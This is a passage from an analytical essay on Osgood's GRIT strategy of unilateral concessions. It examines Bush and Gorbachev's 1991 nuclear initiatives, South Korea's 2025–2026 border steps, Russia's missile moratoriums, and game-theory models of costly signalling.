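Bush worried more about Soviet weakness than about Soviet hostility. During the attempted coup of August 1991, plotters held Gorbachev in Crimea for three days, and Americans asked Bush whether anyone controlled the Soviet arsenal. Sokov and Potter think Moscow shared the worry. The Popular Front of Azerbaijan, an opposition movement with an armed wing, had tried to seize nuclear weapons at the start of the decade, and the Soviet army had already begun moving tactical weapons out of most of the republics. Bidgood and Revill find it unclear whether fears about control of the weapons influenced the Soviet reply. If Sokov and Potter are right, Gorbachev was promising some things his army was already doing.

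Money and prestige also mattered. Vitaly Kataev, a defence official of the Soviet Communist Party, estimated that the October measures would save about 11 billion roubles, a large part of the military budget, while the economy was failing. In November 1991 American intelligence analysts thought Gorbachev had replied so quickly to show Washington that he was still worth dealing with after the coup. They doubted that he could carry out his pledges, according to a summary by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. Many of his own senior officials suspected that the American offer was a trick, and he had to persuade them. His defence minister, a former air force officer, blocked a proposal to give up all Soviet nuclear bombers.

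The United States gave up surprisingly little in Bush's first step. A Joint Staff study had found nuclear artillery shells expensive, trouble-prone and largely obsolete now that conventional weapons were so accurate, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). The navy was interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. NATO had already called for talks on short-range weapons in Europe to begin that autumn, the Los Angeles Times reported two days after the speech in *Bush Acted to Help Gorbachev Control A-Arms*. Bush also wanted savings, since the federal deficit had been about $200 billion the year before. Civilian officials in the Pentagon resisted more than the officers did and insisted on keeping many of the naval warheads in storage. The government did not retire those warheads until after 2010.

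The Reagan administration rejected the Soviet test moratorium in 1985 because it seemed to require no sacrifice from the Soviet Union. Yet Gorbachev welcomed the American decision in 1991 to give up weapons that the American military mostly no longer wanted. The smallness of the sacrifice therefore cannot be the whole reason a rival ignores a concession. Bush's pledges did have the advantage that destroying warheads is much harder to reverse than suspending tests. But the larger difference was that Gorbachev wanted to make matching cuts himself, while Reagan had not wanted to stop testing.

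### How far Bush followed Osgood

Bidgood (2021), in *Just GRIT and Bear It*, counts both Kennedy's and Bush's initiatives as uses of GRIT, and Bunn also presents Bush's as the approach of 1963 working a second time. Bush's initiative partly fits GRIT. He announced a new policy and promised to carry out his measures whether or not Moscow replied. When Gorbachev answered, Bush went further in January, and Yeltsin answered in turn. Bush followed Osgood's third rule, on enlarging the steps, much more closely than Kennedy did.

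Osgood advised starting with small steps, but Bush began by announcing in one evening that the United States would give up whole classes of weapons. This was unlikely to look like weakness, because the United States had just won the Gulf War and the Soviet Union was breaking apart. Osgood's advice is probably meant for rivals of about equal strength, and a much stronger party can start with a concession of any size.

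Bush also made precise requests of Moscow, which Osgood had advised against. He asked it to destroy its ground-launched tactical weapons, remove tactical weapons from its ships and confine its mobile missiles to their garrisons. Gorbachev accepted much of the list and added items of his own. A precise request may do little harm between governments on good terms, and it saves the responder from guessing what the other side wants.

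The most serious difficulty is that little mutual fear remained for GRIT to reduce. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved in July 1991. Bush and Gorbachev, who had known each other since 1985, had signed START that same month, and their governments had worked together against Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Osgood wrote his rules for two hostile governments that each expect the worst, but in 1991 the United States was helping a friendly Soviet government that was losing control of its country. The case is good evidence that unilateral steps can be quick, which mattered when the Soviet Union had three months left, but it is weak evidence about how to calm an enemy.

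### What the lack of verification cost

Neither side's pledges included inspections, an exchange of data or a legal obligation. In his reply, Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding and verifiable treaty on tactical weapons, a part of the reply that Sokov and Potter regard as important and often overlooked. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union had dissolved by the end of December.

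Both sides had promised to put some warheads in "central storage", but they soon disagreed about what this meant. The Americans took it to mean depots far from the bases that housed ships, aircraft and missiles. Russian officials took it to mean any depot under the defence ministry's nuclear directorate, including some at naval bases whose ships could carry the weapons. Each government could therefore believe that it had kept its word. In 2007 the head of that directorate, General Vladimir Verkhovtsev, said that Russia could put tactical weapons back on its ships if necessary. The United States had left itself the same freedom, since Bush's pledge applied only in "normal circumstances".

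Nobody outside the Russian government can say how many warheads Russia eliminated. Russian officials have said since 2004 that they cut tactical weapons by 75 percent, but they have never given the starting number. Estimates of the Soviet arsenal in 1991 range from 12,000 to nearly 21,700, according to the Arms Control Association, so a 75 percent cut would have removed between 9,000 and about 16,300 weapons. The difference of more than 7,000 is larger than the entire American tactical force overseas in 1991. The size of the promised cut is also uncertain, since Verkhovtsev put it at 64 percent and the American analysts of November 1991 put it at 75 percent.

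For a while the two sides exchanged percentage figures through a joint NATO-Russia council, but this stopped after the 1999 war in Kosovo. The United States finished destroying its weapons in 2003, five years later than planned. In 2004 Russian diplomats called their own work "almost complete", but six months later they said that Russia no longer considered itself bound, because the pledges had been a gesture of goodwill. In 2005 the American State Department complained that Russia had not reported on whole categories of weapons. In February 2018 the Russian foreign ministry unexpectedly declared that the pledges "remain fully relevant".

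Sokov and Potter still judge the initiatives a success. They think Russia probably kept eliminating weapons for two or three years after it had disowned the obligation, so the change of tone in 2004 did not reverse the reductions. The evidence is thin, for the reason just given, but no better evidence points the other way. Their argument also fits the motives of 1991, since a government that destroys old weapons because they are costly and hard to guard does not need a promise to continue. The lack of verification would matter much more for weapons that a government wanted to keep.

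Later presidents liked the model because it did not require Senate approval. In November 2001 President George W. Bush proposed to President Putin that both countries cut their long-range arsenals by about two-thirds without a formal agreement. Putin agreed to match the cut but wanted a treaty, and in 2002 they signed a very short one. In 2013 President Obama proposed a joint declaration lowering the limit on long-range warheads by a third, and Russia refused to consider it unless the talks also covered missile defence and conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter conclude that Moscow has generally mistrusted informal arrangements, and that many Russian experts regard even the 2002 treaty as a mistake.

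### Three cases and what they can support

In his 1991 reply to Bush, Gorbachev repeated his 1985 step by announcing a one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Yeltsin extended. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, this prompted members of both parties in Congress to introduce a bill stopping American tests. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, and the United States has kept its moratorium since. Unlike in 1985, the American modernization programme had nearly finished, the Cold War was over, and members of Congress acted when the president had not. These changes probably mattered more than Gorbachev's persistence, because more than four years separated the two Soviet moratoriums.

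Bidgood and Revill add a third case. On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the disposal of American stocks. His advisers had concluded that such weapons were slow and unpredictable and added little for a country with nuclear weapons. Petitions by scientists and criticism of the American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had also made the subject embarrassing. The United States destroyed its stocks in public view and invited the Soviet health minister to a converted laboratory. In early 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed the convention banning biological weapons.

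| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Test moratorium, 1985 | Nuclear initiatives, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations at the time | Cold War rivalry | Distrust, starting to ease | Cooperative |
| State of the weapons | American stocks small and of doubtful use | American programme under way, Soviet one slowing | Both programmes nearly complete |
| Private word beforehand | Apparently none to Moscow | A letter the day before | A briefing and a telephone call the same day |
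| Initiator's reputation with the other side | Soviet military disbelieved the renunciation | Gorbachev almost unknown in Washington | Bush and Gorbachev acquainted for six years |
| Reply | A changed Soviet position after about sixteen months | A counteroffer, and no halt to testing | Matching cuts after eight days |

Nixon's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons is weak evidence for reciprocation. It helped to produce the Biological Weapons Convention, but the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union built up a large secret weapons programme after signing it, as Yeltsin admitted in 1992. This reinforces the lesson of the dispute over central storage. Cheating on biological weapons was also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion.

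Bidgood and Revill acknowledge that they cannot generalise from three American and Soviet cases, and they present their findings as hypotheses. Nearly every condition they consider also favoured a reply in 1991 and was against one in 1985. Trust, the state of weapons programmes, the leaders' acquaintance and the responder's own wishes all differed between the two cases, so comparing them cannot show which mattered. The 1969 case helps a little, because Moscow changed its negotiating position even though relations were poor and it had received no warning.

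They also advise governments, and their cases support some of this advice better than the rest. They recommend discussing an initiative privately before announcing it, so that the other side will not dismiss it as a stunt. Yet Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's notice in 1985, while Bush gave Gorbachev only hours in 1991. Bush's messages were more personal, but the main difference was that Gorbachev was readier to respond than Reagan had been. The advice to state clearly what a pledge covers has stronger support, since one vague phrase in 1991 led to years of argument. The advice to prepare for negotiations does too, since the United States had no answer ready when Gorbachev proposed a treaty.

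Their remark about trust is the most troubling one for Osgood. They write that unilateral steps may be necessary when rivals distrust each other too much to act together, but they also conclude from 1991 that "a fair amount of trust and mutual respect must already exist" for the other side to read such steps correctly. If both statements are true, GRIT is least likely to work when rivals have no other option. The laboratory subjects behaved similarly, failing to recognize friendly partners when initial trust was low.

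Bidgood and Revill similarly advise governments to act when both sides are at a similar stage of modernization. Nuclear-armed states are now modernizing their arsenals, and some are enlarging them, so they expect few replies to nuclear initiatives until those programmes level off, and see better opportunities in space and biology. This may be sound advice for a foreign ministry, but it means waiting until the arms race has slowed, and Osgood proposed his method as a way to slow it.

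## Recent unilateral offers on the Korean border and over missiles

Bidgood and Revill thought a lone concession needs trust, which was scarce on the Korean border in June 2025, when South Korea's new president, Lee Jae-myung, began making concessions there without first asking for an agreement. North Korea switched off its loudspeakers after Lee switched off South Korea's. Two months later, South Korean soldiers thought they saw North Korea make a further concession, but North Korea denied it. North Korea has also continued to lay mines and build walls along its side of the border.

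### From the 2018 agreement to the loudspeakers

In September 2018 South Korean President Moon Jae-in and North Korean leader Kim Jong-un met in Pyongyang, and their governments adopted a military agreement. Each side promised to stop all hostile acts on land, at sea and in the air, and to stay out of territory the other controlled. The researcher Jung Il-young summarizes these terms in OhmyNews' *이재명 정부의 한반도 평화공존 정책이 성공하려면* (2026), a Korean article on what President Lee Jae-myung's policy of peaceful coexistence needs to succeed.

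Relations began to sour the next year, when Kim's summit with President Trump in Hanoi failed. Pietrewicz (2026), in *Lee Jae-myung's Inter-Korean Policy*, writes that North Korean officials decided more dialogue with Seoul would not get them a deal with Washington. They also came to see close ties with a democratic, capitalist neighbour as a threat to the regime. This is a problem for GRIT, which Osgood designed to relieve a fear of attack, because a government that fears contact may find a friendly gesture more alarming than a hostile one.

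The agreement collapsed in stages. In November 2023 North Korea launched a spy satellite, Seoul suspended the limits on flights near the border, and Pyongyang renounced the rest. The following month Kim declared an end to dialogue and called the South his main enemy. In June 2024 President Yoon Suk-yeol's government suspended the whole agreement. It then restarted propaganda broadcasts and sent drones over Pyongyang that autumn, according to *이재명 정부의 한반도 평화정책, 중요한 게 빠졌다*, an OhmyNews article by a critic who wants Lee to go much further. The North used its own speakers, and a reporter for The Washington Times (2025) who was on a South Korean island that February heard howls and white noise from them.

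### What Seoul did and what came back

Lee took office on 4 June 2025. The table sets his main steps beside the North's conduct and its statements, which often disagree.

| Date | Seoul's step | Notice | What Pyongyang did | What Pyongyang said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Stops its loudspeaker broadcasts | None, the order took effect the same day | Stopped its own broadcasts | Gave Seoul no credit |
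| Early August 2025 | Takes down its loudspeakers | Public as the work began | Took some down, according to Seoul | Denied removing any |
| 15 August 2025 | Promises to restore the 2018 agreement in stages | A promise only | No matching step | Kept to its refusal of talks |
| By February 2026 | Curbs private leaflets and drones, and apologizes for drone flights | Apology after the flights | Did not raise military tension, according to a supporter | Welcomed the apology but kept its "two hostile states" line |
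| 23 October 2026 | Renews an offer of talks on where the border runs | An offer only | No talks by late November | Attacked a UN call for dialogue |

In the first exchange, the South stopped its border broadcasts and the North fell silent too. Spohr, in *South Korea's Sunshine Policy*, therefore judges that the halt had an effect. The South did not give the advance notice that Osgood wanted, but soldiers on the other side could hear that the broadcasts had stopped. Pyongyang disliked the K-pop and news they carried, and it could match the step exactly by stopping its own broadcasts. Villagers on both sides got their quiet back at once. This was about as easy a first step as an initiator could choose, so the North's response shows little about how it would treat a harder one.

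### The answer that Pyongyang denied

On 9 August 2025, days after South Korea removed its border loudspeakers, its Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that North Korean troops had begun dismantling theirs in some sections, but said they had yet to confirm removal along the whole front. Connor (2025), in *North Korea starts to dismantle border loudspeakers*, called it one of the first reciprocal steps from Pyongyang. On 14 August Kim Yo-jong, the leader's sister, who regularly speaks for him, denied this: "We have never removed loudspeakers installed on the border area." She added that the North was not willing to remove them, according to The Independent's *Kim Jong Un's sister denies North Korea has removed border loudspeakers*.

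Both accounts may be partly true. An Associated Press photograph, reprinted with the agency's article *North Korea says it will resume propaganda broadcasts across border* (2026), shows a North Korean soldier beside loudspeakers at a guard post on 26 February 2026. The troops may have taken down only some of the loudspeakers, or put them back later.

The denial left Seoul unsure whether it had received the reply that would justify a larger step under GRIT. Seoul may also have made the denial more likely by publicizing what it saw. Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy who contributed to the annex of Bidgood and Revill's study, thinks the rush to claim public credit has spoiled promising initiatives, and he advises initiators to act as an "unsung hero". He is referring to the initiator's own steps, but the advice also applies to publicizing the responder's. North Korea, which has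 declared the South a permanent enemy, could quietly remove a few loudspeakers, but would find it harder to admit this once Seoul had told the world's press. Osgood expected publicity to encourage a response, but in this case it may have led North Korea to deny one.

The drone apology is the only step that Pyongyang openly welcomed. The supporter's article that reports this, OhmyNews' *이재명 정부의 한반도 평화공존 정책 쟁점과 과제* (February 2026), argued that the two sides could go on easing tension for a while without talking, mainly because the North's language had been more aggressive than its military conduct. It also noted that the congress of the North's ruling party that month had said little about the South. Park Won-gon, a professor of North Korean studies, gives a darker account of the congress in *Kim Yo-jong's barrage of words despite vow to act*. Kim Jong-un called the South the "most hostile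 entity" there and ordered five years of border fortification and new weapons. The events of the autumn fit Park's reading better.

### The larger step that never came

Under Osgood's rules, the next concession after the loudspeakers stopped should have been bigger. On 15 August 2025, the day after Kim Yo-jong's denial, Lee promised that Seoul would restore the 2018 agreement in stages, moving first. A year later he had not done so. Jung reports that the defence ministry's half-yearly briefing to the president in August 2026 did not mention the agreement. Some South Koreans object that restoring it would weaken security by restricting the army's training near the front. Jung doubts that such training is worth much while the North is building anti-tank barriers across the zone.

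By Osgood's standard of punctual steps, an initiator who announces a step and then delays it is worse off than one who announced nothing. Lee's ministries also disagreed in public, with his foreign minister calling the unification ministry's plan for four-way talks idealistic. Meanwhile, the government drafted a defence budget of 73 trillion won, with the largest increase on record. That spending is compatible with Osgood's rule about keeping enough conventional force, but Pyongyang had no particular reason to believe the speeches rather than the budget.

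Washington made the biggest concession of the period. On 17 August 2026 Trump announced that he had ordered a sharp cut in the joint American and South Korean exercise that had started that day, and the exercise ended early. In November American and South Korean officials still saw little prospect of Trump meeting Kim that year, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea sees little prospect of US-North Korea contact around APEC* (2026).

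On 18 September Lee acknowledged that dialogue between the Koreas had ceased and tensions had risen (The Korea Times, *Lee reaffirms commitment to establishing peace regime on Korean Peninsula*, 2026). Three days later two mines exploded about ten metres south of the Military Demarcation Line, the border in the middle of the Demilitarized Zone, and injured three South Korean officers who were clearing a patrol route. The South's military concluded that the mines were North Korean, and the US-led United Nations Command called the incident a violation of the armistice. Pyongyang said that Seoul had made it up. On 1 October Lee told an Armed Forces Day ceremony that he would keep taking practical steps to lower tension (Yi, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*, 2026).

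Later that month Kim Yo-jong announced that the North would resume its broadcasts before the end of October. Seoul promised an unspecified "proportionate measure" if it did (Park Ji-won, 2026, *Seoul mulls 'proportionate measure' over Pyongyang's loudspeaker threat*). The next day it repeated its offer of military talks on the exact position of the line (Joon Ha Park, 2026, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*). Pairing a threatened response with an offer of talks is close to Osgood's measured response. Soldiers heard what seemed to be a test broadcast on 29 October (The Korea Herald, 2026, *N. Korea appears to test propaganda loudspeakers along border*), but Park Won-gon notes that the deadline passed without a confirmed broadcast. On 12 November a South Korean official reported nothing new at the border beyond preparations.

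The exchange of June 2025 had lasted seventeen months, but little else had lasted. In *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says*, also by Joon Ha Park, a retired general who once negotiated with the North says the two sides no longer recognize the same line. North Korean troops were still crossing the line as the South understands it, and South Korean troops were still firing warning shots at them.

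### Whether it looked weak

South Koreans have criticized the policy from several directions. Yu Yong-weon, an opposition member of the National Assembly's defence committee, complained in November 2026 that daily warning shots were not reducing the crossings and called for stronger action. Jeong's *North Korean troops cross military demarcation line 40 times since October* gives the military figures that Yu obtained: about 20 crossings in August, 30 in September, 30 in October and 10 in the first four weeks of November. The drop in November may only reflect slower construction in cold weather.

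Chae Seong-jun, a professor of military studies, objects to a different part of the policy in *나토 조약 5조보다 앞에 있는 3조*, a newspaper column on lessons from the NATO treaty. Lee has proposed that the North halt its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, then reduce its arsenal and finally give it up. Chae accepts that a phased approach may be realistic, but he warns that relief without verification or a timetable for dismantlement would lead Pyongyang to conclude that building weapons brings rewards. He also wants the relief to be reversible. South Korean experts split along these lines in September, some calling the plan realistic and others a roadmap for accepting the North as a nuclear power, according to 헤럴드경제's *북핵 현실 반영한 단계적 접근" vs "사실상 북핵 인정위한 로드맵* (2026). However, the plan is an ordinary bargain in which each side gives something in return, so Chae's objection does not apply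 to the loudspeakers or the leaflets.

In *South Korea's early move on broadcasts demonstrates poor diplomatic advice*, a commentator who writes as Junotane (2025) did not object to halting the broadcasts but thought Lee should have arranged it with Washington first. The critic in OhmyNews who wants Lee to go further complains that he stopped after the first gestures, and that he talks of respecting the North while avoiding its official name.

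If the concessions had invited aggression, the North's behaviour should have changed after June 2025. But the North had begun fortifying the border in April 2024, when Yoon was in office, and the party congress of February 2026 made the work a five-year programme. In October Kim Yo-jong claimed that Lee's government was more confrontational than Yoon's, which she would be unlikely to say if she thought his government was losing its nerve. The North seems to be following a plan it made for its own reasons, which a tougher South Korean president would not have prevented. This also counts against Lee's supporters, because concessions would not change such a plan either. It remains possible that officials in Pyongyang thought the mines were a smaller risk with Lee in office.

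No official or analyst seems to have called Lee's policy GRIT. A War on the Rocks article did use the term when it urged the Biden administration to try Osgood's method on North Korea, with conciliatory steps backed by strong deterrence and denuclearization as a long-term aim rather than an opening demand. Lee's policy shares some of these features, but his commitment to reciprocity, which Daum sees as the difference between him and Moon, fits poorly with Osgood's ninth rule. In practice he has been more patient than that commitment suggests. He has also been less ambitious than Osgood would have liked, taking no sizable unilateral military step after the summer of 2025.

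### Russia's moratorium on missiles

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would withdraw, accusing Russia of breaking the treaty with its 9M729 cruise missile. The next day President Putin declared that Russia would not deploy missiles in the banned range, in Europe or elsewhere, until American ones appeared in the same region. In September he wrote to the leaders of several dozen states to explain the offer, and in October 2020 he added that he was ready for mutual inspections. Washington showed no interest in discussing the offer until early 2022, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025.

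Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian missile specialist, defends the moratorium in the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study. He argues that Russia deployed no such missiles on any meaningful scale for six years, and that this somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe. He also reports the opposing argument that Russia held back because its industry could not build the missiles. A moratorium is easy to keep while neither side has much to deploy, and this may have been true of the United States as well, which had to develop weapons that the treaty had banned for thirty years.

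Other facts make Russia's restraint look weaker. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, which Stefanovich counts as a combat test, not a deployment. By the end of October 2025 Ukraine was accusing Russia of using the 9M729 against it. If that is right, Russia had the missile ready for use within three months of ending its promise. This would weaken the argument about industrial capacity, but it would also mean that Russia could easily reverse its promise.

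Governments have often dismissed unilateral offers as attempts to "delude world public opinion", a phrase that Bidgood and Revill quote. There was a specific reason to suspect this offer. If Washington was right about the 9M729, Russia already had a missile that the United States lacked, and a freeze would have preserved its lead. American officials had made the same complaint about Gorbachev's test moratorium. Russia had displayed the missile to foreign officials in January 2019, but most NATO governments seem to have ignored the event, and looking at a missile on display cannot establish its range.

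The 2020 offer of inspections was better, and would have taken little effort to examine. Zhao thinks ignoring a rival's proposal is rarely constructive and asking detailed questions about it works better. If NATO had asked where inspectors could go and what they could measure, it would have exposed an empty offer within months, and a real one might have led to something. Because nobody asked, Stefanovich and his critics are left to argue about motives.

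### The offer to keep the New START limits

Putin made a narrower offer on 22 September 2025. He proposed that Russia and the United States keep to the ceilings of New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces, for one year after its expiry in February 2026. In March 2026 Stefanovich thought that both countries were informally observing the ceilings to some extent, which he saw as grounds for optimism.

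Putin's offer to keep to New START's limits for a year is the most modest of these offers, and possibly the soundest. Neither country had to destroy anything, and each could reciprocate by staying within the limits. But with the treaty gone, neither government has to admit inspectors. Satellite images can show how many missile silos and submarines a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries, and adding warheads to existing missiles is the fastest way to exceed the limits. Stefanovich's impression that both sides were complying therefore applies only to the visible part of the arsenals. Many in Washington are also calling for the limits to be reconsidered because China, which made no promise, is expanding its forces. The year Putin offered ends in February 2027.

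### Restraint without talks

India and Pakistan each declared a moratorium on nuclear testing after their tests in May 1998. Both moratoriums have lasted through repeated crises, with no treaty between the countries and nobody to enforce them. In the annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, Rabia Akhtar, a Pakistani scholar of nuclear policy, argues that such steps need not lead to an agreement. They buy time, signal that a government does not want to escalate, and create "pockets of predictability" in an otherwise dangerous relationship. By that reasoning, she would not judge any of the offers in this section by whether negotiations followed.

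The argument is weak because almost any lull can count as buying time. India and Pakistan have kept expanding and modernizing their forces during the moratoriums, as Akhtar acknowledges, and each had finished a round of tests when it stopped. Stopping probably required little sacrifice at first. But the moratoriums have now held for twenty-eight years, far longer than Gorbachev's did, and each year without a test by one government has spared the other from deciding whether to respond.

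The halt in loudspeaker broadcasts on the Korean border is a smaller case of the same kind. It has not led to talks, and the North has used the time to build walls, an outcome Osgood did not have in mind when he asked initiators to persist. Still, in October 2026, with three officers in hospital and both armies on alert, Pyongyang threatened to switch its speakers back on but apparently did not, so Seoul never had to decide what a proportionate measure would be.

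## When a concession looks like weakness

Some of President Lee's critics in South Korea feared that rewarding Pyongyang once would teach it to expect another reward. In *The Art of Commitment*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained the reasoning behind such fears as it applied to the United States during the Cold War. Washington kept troops in places such as West Berlin, where they were far too few to win a battle, because if it did not react in one place, Soviet leaders would stop believing that it would react in the next. Schelling defined "loss of face" as the loss of Soviet belief that the United States would do elsewhere and later what it insisted it would do here and now.

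Schelling joked that if the United States let the Soviets have California and then attacked them in full force when they reached for Texas, the Soviets "could sue for breach of promise", because the United States, by not acting, had all but told them that Texas was theirs too. In this most serious version of the case against unilateral concessions, the opponent doesn't have to be greedy or reckless. A government that gives way knows where it means to stop, but its opponent has to guess, and a wrong guess can start a war that neither side wanted. Schelling thought the Communist governments had probably miscalculated in this way over Korea in 1950, though he knew of no decisive evidence that they had acted on the American speech that left South Korea outside the US defence perimeter.

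A government can't easily explain away such a retreat. Schelling thought that words alone could neither create a real commitment nor cancel one. After the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, American officials argued that it violated none of their essential rights, but he thought that few people found this fully persuasive and that the United States had lost something in the episode. An initiator who claims to be conceding out of confidence has the same difficulty, since a frightened government would make the same claim.

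Schelling's examples, however, are mostly retreats under pressure, and the pressure causes much of the damage. In 1958 the United States felt unable to let Chinese Communist forces take Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, although it might have preferred the Communists to have taken it in 1949. Under GRIT the initiator chooses what to concede and when, so it can start with things it has never threatened to fight for, such as radio jamming. That helps, but Schelling also observed that governments acquire commitments without intending to, and that neither side fully controls what the other expects. A step the initiator considers trivial may be one its opponent assumed it would never take.

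### Wanting peace and giving way

A responder may conclude from a concession that the initiator wants peace, and may also conclude that it will give way if pressed. Both can be true of the same government, because the first is about its aims and the second is about how much it will endure to keep what it has. Which matters more depends on what the responder wants. The table uses the payoffs from Yoder and Haynes's explanation of Kydd's model, with holding back and arming as the two moves.

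| Outcome for one side | A friendly side gets | A hostile side gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It arms while the other holds back | 1 | 2 |
| Both arm | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while the other arms | −1 | −1 |

If a friendly responder believes the initiator will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 from holding back and p from arming. The two are equal when p is one half, so the responder holds back once it thinks the initiator is more likely than not to do the same. Only fear that the initiator will arm would lead it to arm, and evidence that the initiator wants peace removes that fear. It has little interest in whether the initiator would yield to pressure, because it has no wish to apply any.

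A hostile responder always does one point better by arming. If it learns that the initiator is peaceful, it still arms, but expects to get 2 points instead of 0. Only the prospect of punishment in later rounds can restrain it. Suppose that the initiator may answer exploitation by arming for the next three rounds, in which case the responder would lose 1 point in each. Exploitation gains it 1 point now and risks 3 later, so it will exploit the initiator if it puts the chance of retaliation below one in three. A concession that lowers its estimate of that chance from a half to a quarter would therefore lead it to exploit an initiator it had been cooperating with.

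Osgood had a frightened adversary in mind, while Schelling was thinking of one looking for a weakness to exploit. Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* proposes Osgood's plan as an alternative to escalation in Ukraine. The plan might suit the situation if Russia invaded out of fear. But if Russia wants territory, a small conciliatory step by Ukraine would mainly show Russia how tired the Ukrainians are.

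### Why restraint costs a hostile government more

A costly signal is an act that a party with hostile aims would lose too much by imitating. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, built a theory of reassurance on such signals and used it to discuss Gorbachev's conduct at the end of the Cold War. His central result is that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

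The payoffs above meet this condition because a hostile government gives up more by holding back than a friendly one does. Both lose the same amount if they hold back and the other side arms. But if the other side also holds back, a friendly government gets the outcome it likes best, while a hostile one misses the outcome it would have preferred, which was to arm while the other side didn't.

In the two-round game that Yoder and Haynes tested, these payoffs limit which first steps are useful. Let t be the chance that the other player is friendly, and s the size of the first round relative to the second.

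A hostile player that pretends to be friendly gives up s in the first round, whichever kind of player it meets. It has a chance t of meeting a friendly player, who will trust it in the second round and let it gain 2. Pretending is therefore not worthwhile if s is greater than 2t.

Compared with arming, a friendly player that holds back in the first round loses s if the other player is hostile and gains s if the other is friendly. Two friendly players also recognize each other after that round, and each gains 2 more. If the chance t that the other player is friendly is below one half, holding back is worthwhile only if s is less than 2t / (1 − 2t).

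When t is 0.3, only friendly players hold back if s is between 0.6 and 1.5. The upper limit is the lower one divided by 1 − 2t, which is less than 1, so the upper limit is always higher and some suitable first step exists however small t is.

Offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about one another, doubt that governments can find such a step in practice. A concession also makes a friendly state easier to attack, so they see a "Goldilocks problem": a step large enough to discourage imitators may be too dangerous for anybody to take, and one small enough to be safe will be copied. The algebra shows that a suitable step can exist, but not how a government could find it. If each side gives the other a 0.1 chance of being friendly instead of 0.3, a first step of 0.7 is almost three times too large for a friendly government to risk. If the chance is 0.4, the same step is too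 small and hostile governments will copy it. Nobody can measure a troop withdrawal as a fraction of a future settlement with anything like that precision.

The 321 people who played Yoder and Haynes's game for money cooperated much less than the theory predicted, although the conditions were designed to favour cooperation. Even with high initial trust and a well-chosen first round, pairs of friendly players both cooperated in the second round at most 54 percent of the time. With low initial trust and mid-range first-round stakes, such pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time.

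### Nine small steps or one costly one

A worked example shows how much a responder can learn from a concession. The responder is friendly and has the payoffs above, so it will reciprocate once it estimates at least a 0.5 chance that the initiator is sincere. Its initial estimate is 0.3, so out of 100 governments in the initiator's position, 30 would be sincere and 70 would not. In this example, the sincere ones always make the concession.

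If the concession is small and safe, most insincere governments will make it too, as a trick or for the good publicity. Suppose 63 of the 70 insincere governments, or 90 percent, do. Of the 93 governments that concede, 30 are sincere, so the responder's belief that the other side is sincere rises only from 0.30 to 30/93, or about 0.32. If the concession gives up so much that only 20 percent of the insincere governments would imitate it, 14 of them join the 30 sincere ones. The belief then rises at once to 30/44, or about 0.68, and the responder reciprocates.

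Small steps can still add up. Each one multiplies the responder's odds that the initiator is sincere by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The middle column of the table shows the resulting probability, which is just under 0.5 after eight steps and above 0.5 after nine.

| Small steps made | Belief if insincere initiators decide afresh each time | Belief if half of them are patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
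| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.499 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

The nine-step figure depends on the steps being independent, meaning that an insincere initiator decides anew each time and a tenth of those remaining drop out at every step. But a patient deceiver that is willing to make one small concession in order to be trusted with something larger will usually make the next eight as well. If all 63 imitators are of this kind, the responder learns nothing after the first step, and its belief stays at 0.32. In the right-hand column, half of the insincere initiators always make the step and the other half make it 80 percent of the time. The first step then has the same effect as before, but the belief rises toward 0.46 and never reaches 0.5, so the responder never has enough reason to answer, however long it watches.

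The central tension in GRIT is that a step safe enough for a sincere government is usually safe enough for an insincere one, so taking it is weak evidence of sincerity. For this reason Bidgood and Revill recommend measures that are "difficult to reverse and sufficiently costly" to demonstrate real interest, whereas Bunn wants reversible steps.

The imitation rates in the example are invented, but Yoder and Haynes's experiment suggests that they aren't far-fetched. Friendly players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest. If about half of the players were friendly, hostile players made such moves at least two-thirds as often as friendly ones at the lowest stakes, but only about a fifth as often at the highest. The example does favor the initiator by assuming that sincere governments always concede, whereas many friendly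 players in the experiment held back when the stakes were high.

There is a partial way out, because what matters in Kydd's model is how much more a step would hurt a hostile government than a friendly one. Suppose Arden and Brask face each other across a river, and Arden sends its pontoon bridges to the far end of the country. It loses little if it only means to hold its own bank, but a lot if it plans to cross. Yoder and Haynes list measures that other scholars have proposed on this principle, such as investing in mainly defensive weapons, passing up easy chances to expand and joining institutions that limit what a state can do. Offensive realists reply that few weapons are purely defensive, and Arden might want those bridges for a counter-attack. Still, if two steps are equally risky for the initiator, it should choose the one that would hurt an aggressor more. Osgood came close to this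 in 1959 when he asked for steps that the other side would clearly see as reducing the threat, but he never explicitly made the comparison with a hostile initiator.

### How well Osgood's safeguards work

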